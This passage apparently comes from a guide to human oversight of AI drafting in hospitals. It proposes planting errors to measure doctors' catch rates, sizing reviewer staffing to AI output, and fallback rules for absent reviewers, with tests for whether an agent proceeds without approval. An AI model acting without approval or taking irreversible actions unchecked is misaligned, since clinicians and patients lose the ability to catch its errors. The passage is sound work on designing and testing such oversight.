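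A hospital could start by planting errors in drafts and measuring the share that doctors catch while reviewing on their usual phones, between their usual meetings. If they caught 140 of 200 errors, the catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 76% if the judgements were independent. The hospital should also count rejections of correct drafts, and report results for phones and desks separately, because an average of 70% could combine 80% at desks with 30% on phones.

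The design should state how many drafts a reviewer can check per hour at the assumed catch rate. Suppose a hospital's doctors catch 70% of errors when each checks 20 drafts an hour, and the AI produces 60 drafts an hour. The hospital then needs three doctors reviewing at once. With only one, it can let the queue grow, leave two-thirds of the drafts unread, or ask her to check 60 an hour, a speed at which her catch rate is unknown.

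Finally, the design should specify what happens when no one is paying attention. The "stop" button in Article 14 is useless if everyone who could press it is in a meeting. Drafts could wait, and urgent ones could go to a named colleague after ten minutes. An agent could continue work it can undo, but not send messages, make payments or delete files. A lack of response should never count as approval. The hospital can test this by sending a harmless request while the usual reviewer is away, then checking whether it waited, reached the colleague or went through without approval.
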